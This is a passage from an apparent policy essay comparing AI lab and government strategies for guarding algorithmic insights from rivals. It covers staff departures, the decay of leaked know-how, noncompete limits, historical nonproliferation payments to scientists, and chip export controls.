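| Davidson and Hadshar | None specified | Better security, with or without a merger | Part of general security | Depends on how much one insider knows |
| *AI 2027* (a forecast) | A few months, for safety | China steals them | China constantly poaches insights | The rival stays close |
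| AI Futures Project's Plan A | None | Protected against leading states | Publish nearly everything | Expected, so limit chips and new methods |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | None | Protected against terrorists | Vetting and insider programmes | Rivals still deter each other |
| Amodei | A few years, for military advantage and safety | Company policy | Government help, but few details | Chips preserve part of the lead |
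| MIRI's treaty | None | No more capable general models | Restrict new research | Old methods remain known |
| Zuckerberg | A first-mover advantage | Release them | No separate proposal | Little changes |
| Abiri | None | Safety rules for models | Expects expertise to spread | Expected |

Aschenbrenner, the AI Futures Project and MIRI address insights most directly. Aschenbrenner would guard them, the AI Futures Project would publish them, and MIRI would stop producing them. Hendrycks and colleagues propose real measures, but only against attackers weaker than a superpower. Amodei and the White House acknowledge the problem but don't develop a plan for it. Abiri uses it to argue against relying on a lead. Zuckerberg's essay is mainly about model weights and doesn't treat know-how as a separate problem.

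Some of these gaps may exist because the strategies are short or abstract. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, argues that nobody has publicly worked through the rival plans in as much detail as Plan A, so they may contain hidden problems. Larsen co-wrote Plan A, but the point is reasonable, because anyone writing a year-by-year scenario has to decide where the researchers live and what happens when one resigns, details that a brief call for secrecy can leave out.

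### Can any measure reach what people already know?

Most of the measures in these strategies control who learns new methods, but none can make researchers forget the methods they already know. If a company cuts access from 1,000 people to 100, the other 900 still know what they learned before the change.

The knowledge of people who leave a company loses value over time. If methods improve threefold a year, what they remember is a third as efficient as the company's current methods after one year and a ninth after two. Secrecy therefore takes time to produce a lead. Suppose a company has no hardware advantage and its insights have been leaking instantly. If it stops every leak today, it gains no lead at first, but after a year it would be almost five months ahead, provided that its rival made no discoveries of its own. A company that wants to use a lead for a safety pause has to tighten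 its secrecy long before the pause begins.

Aschenbrenner's project and the strictest arrangement in the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* both include limits on staff leaving. These limits help protect knowledge people already have by keeping them away from rivals until it is out of date. Google DeepMind's noncompetes do the same on a smaller scale. But the limits don't apply to people who have already left, and current staff could resign before the rules took effect. They also do less to protect tacit knowledge, which may stay useful for years.

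Governments can also try to influence what people do with their knowledge. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western countries paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, and Barnett and Scher suggest studying such programmes. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists. About 20% said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, but those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. This is some evidence that the payments helped, although the survey measured what scientists said, not what they did. Paying leading AI researchers would be much more expensive, because they can earn far more than Russian scientists did in the 1990s.

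The law can punish someone for passing on a secret, but it can't take the secret back from whoever receives it. In 1979 the US government used the born-secret doctrine to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

Chip controls limit what a recipient can do with a method, however they learned it. They are the only major measure in these strategies that still helps after a researcher has left and told a rival everything. But they help only against recipients who are short of chips, and none of the big American laboratories is short of chips compared with the others.
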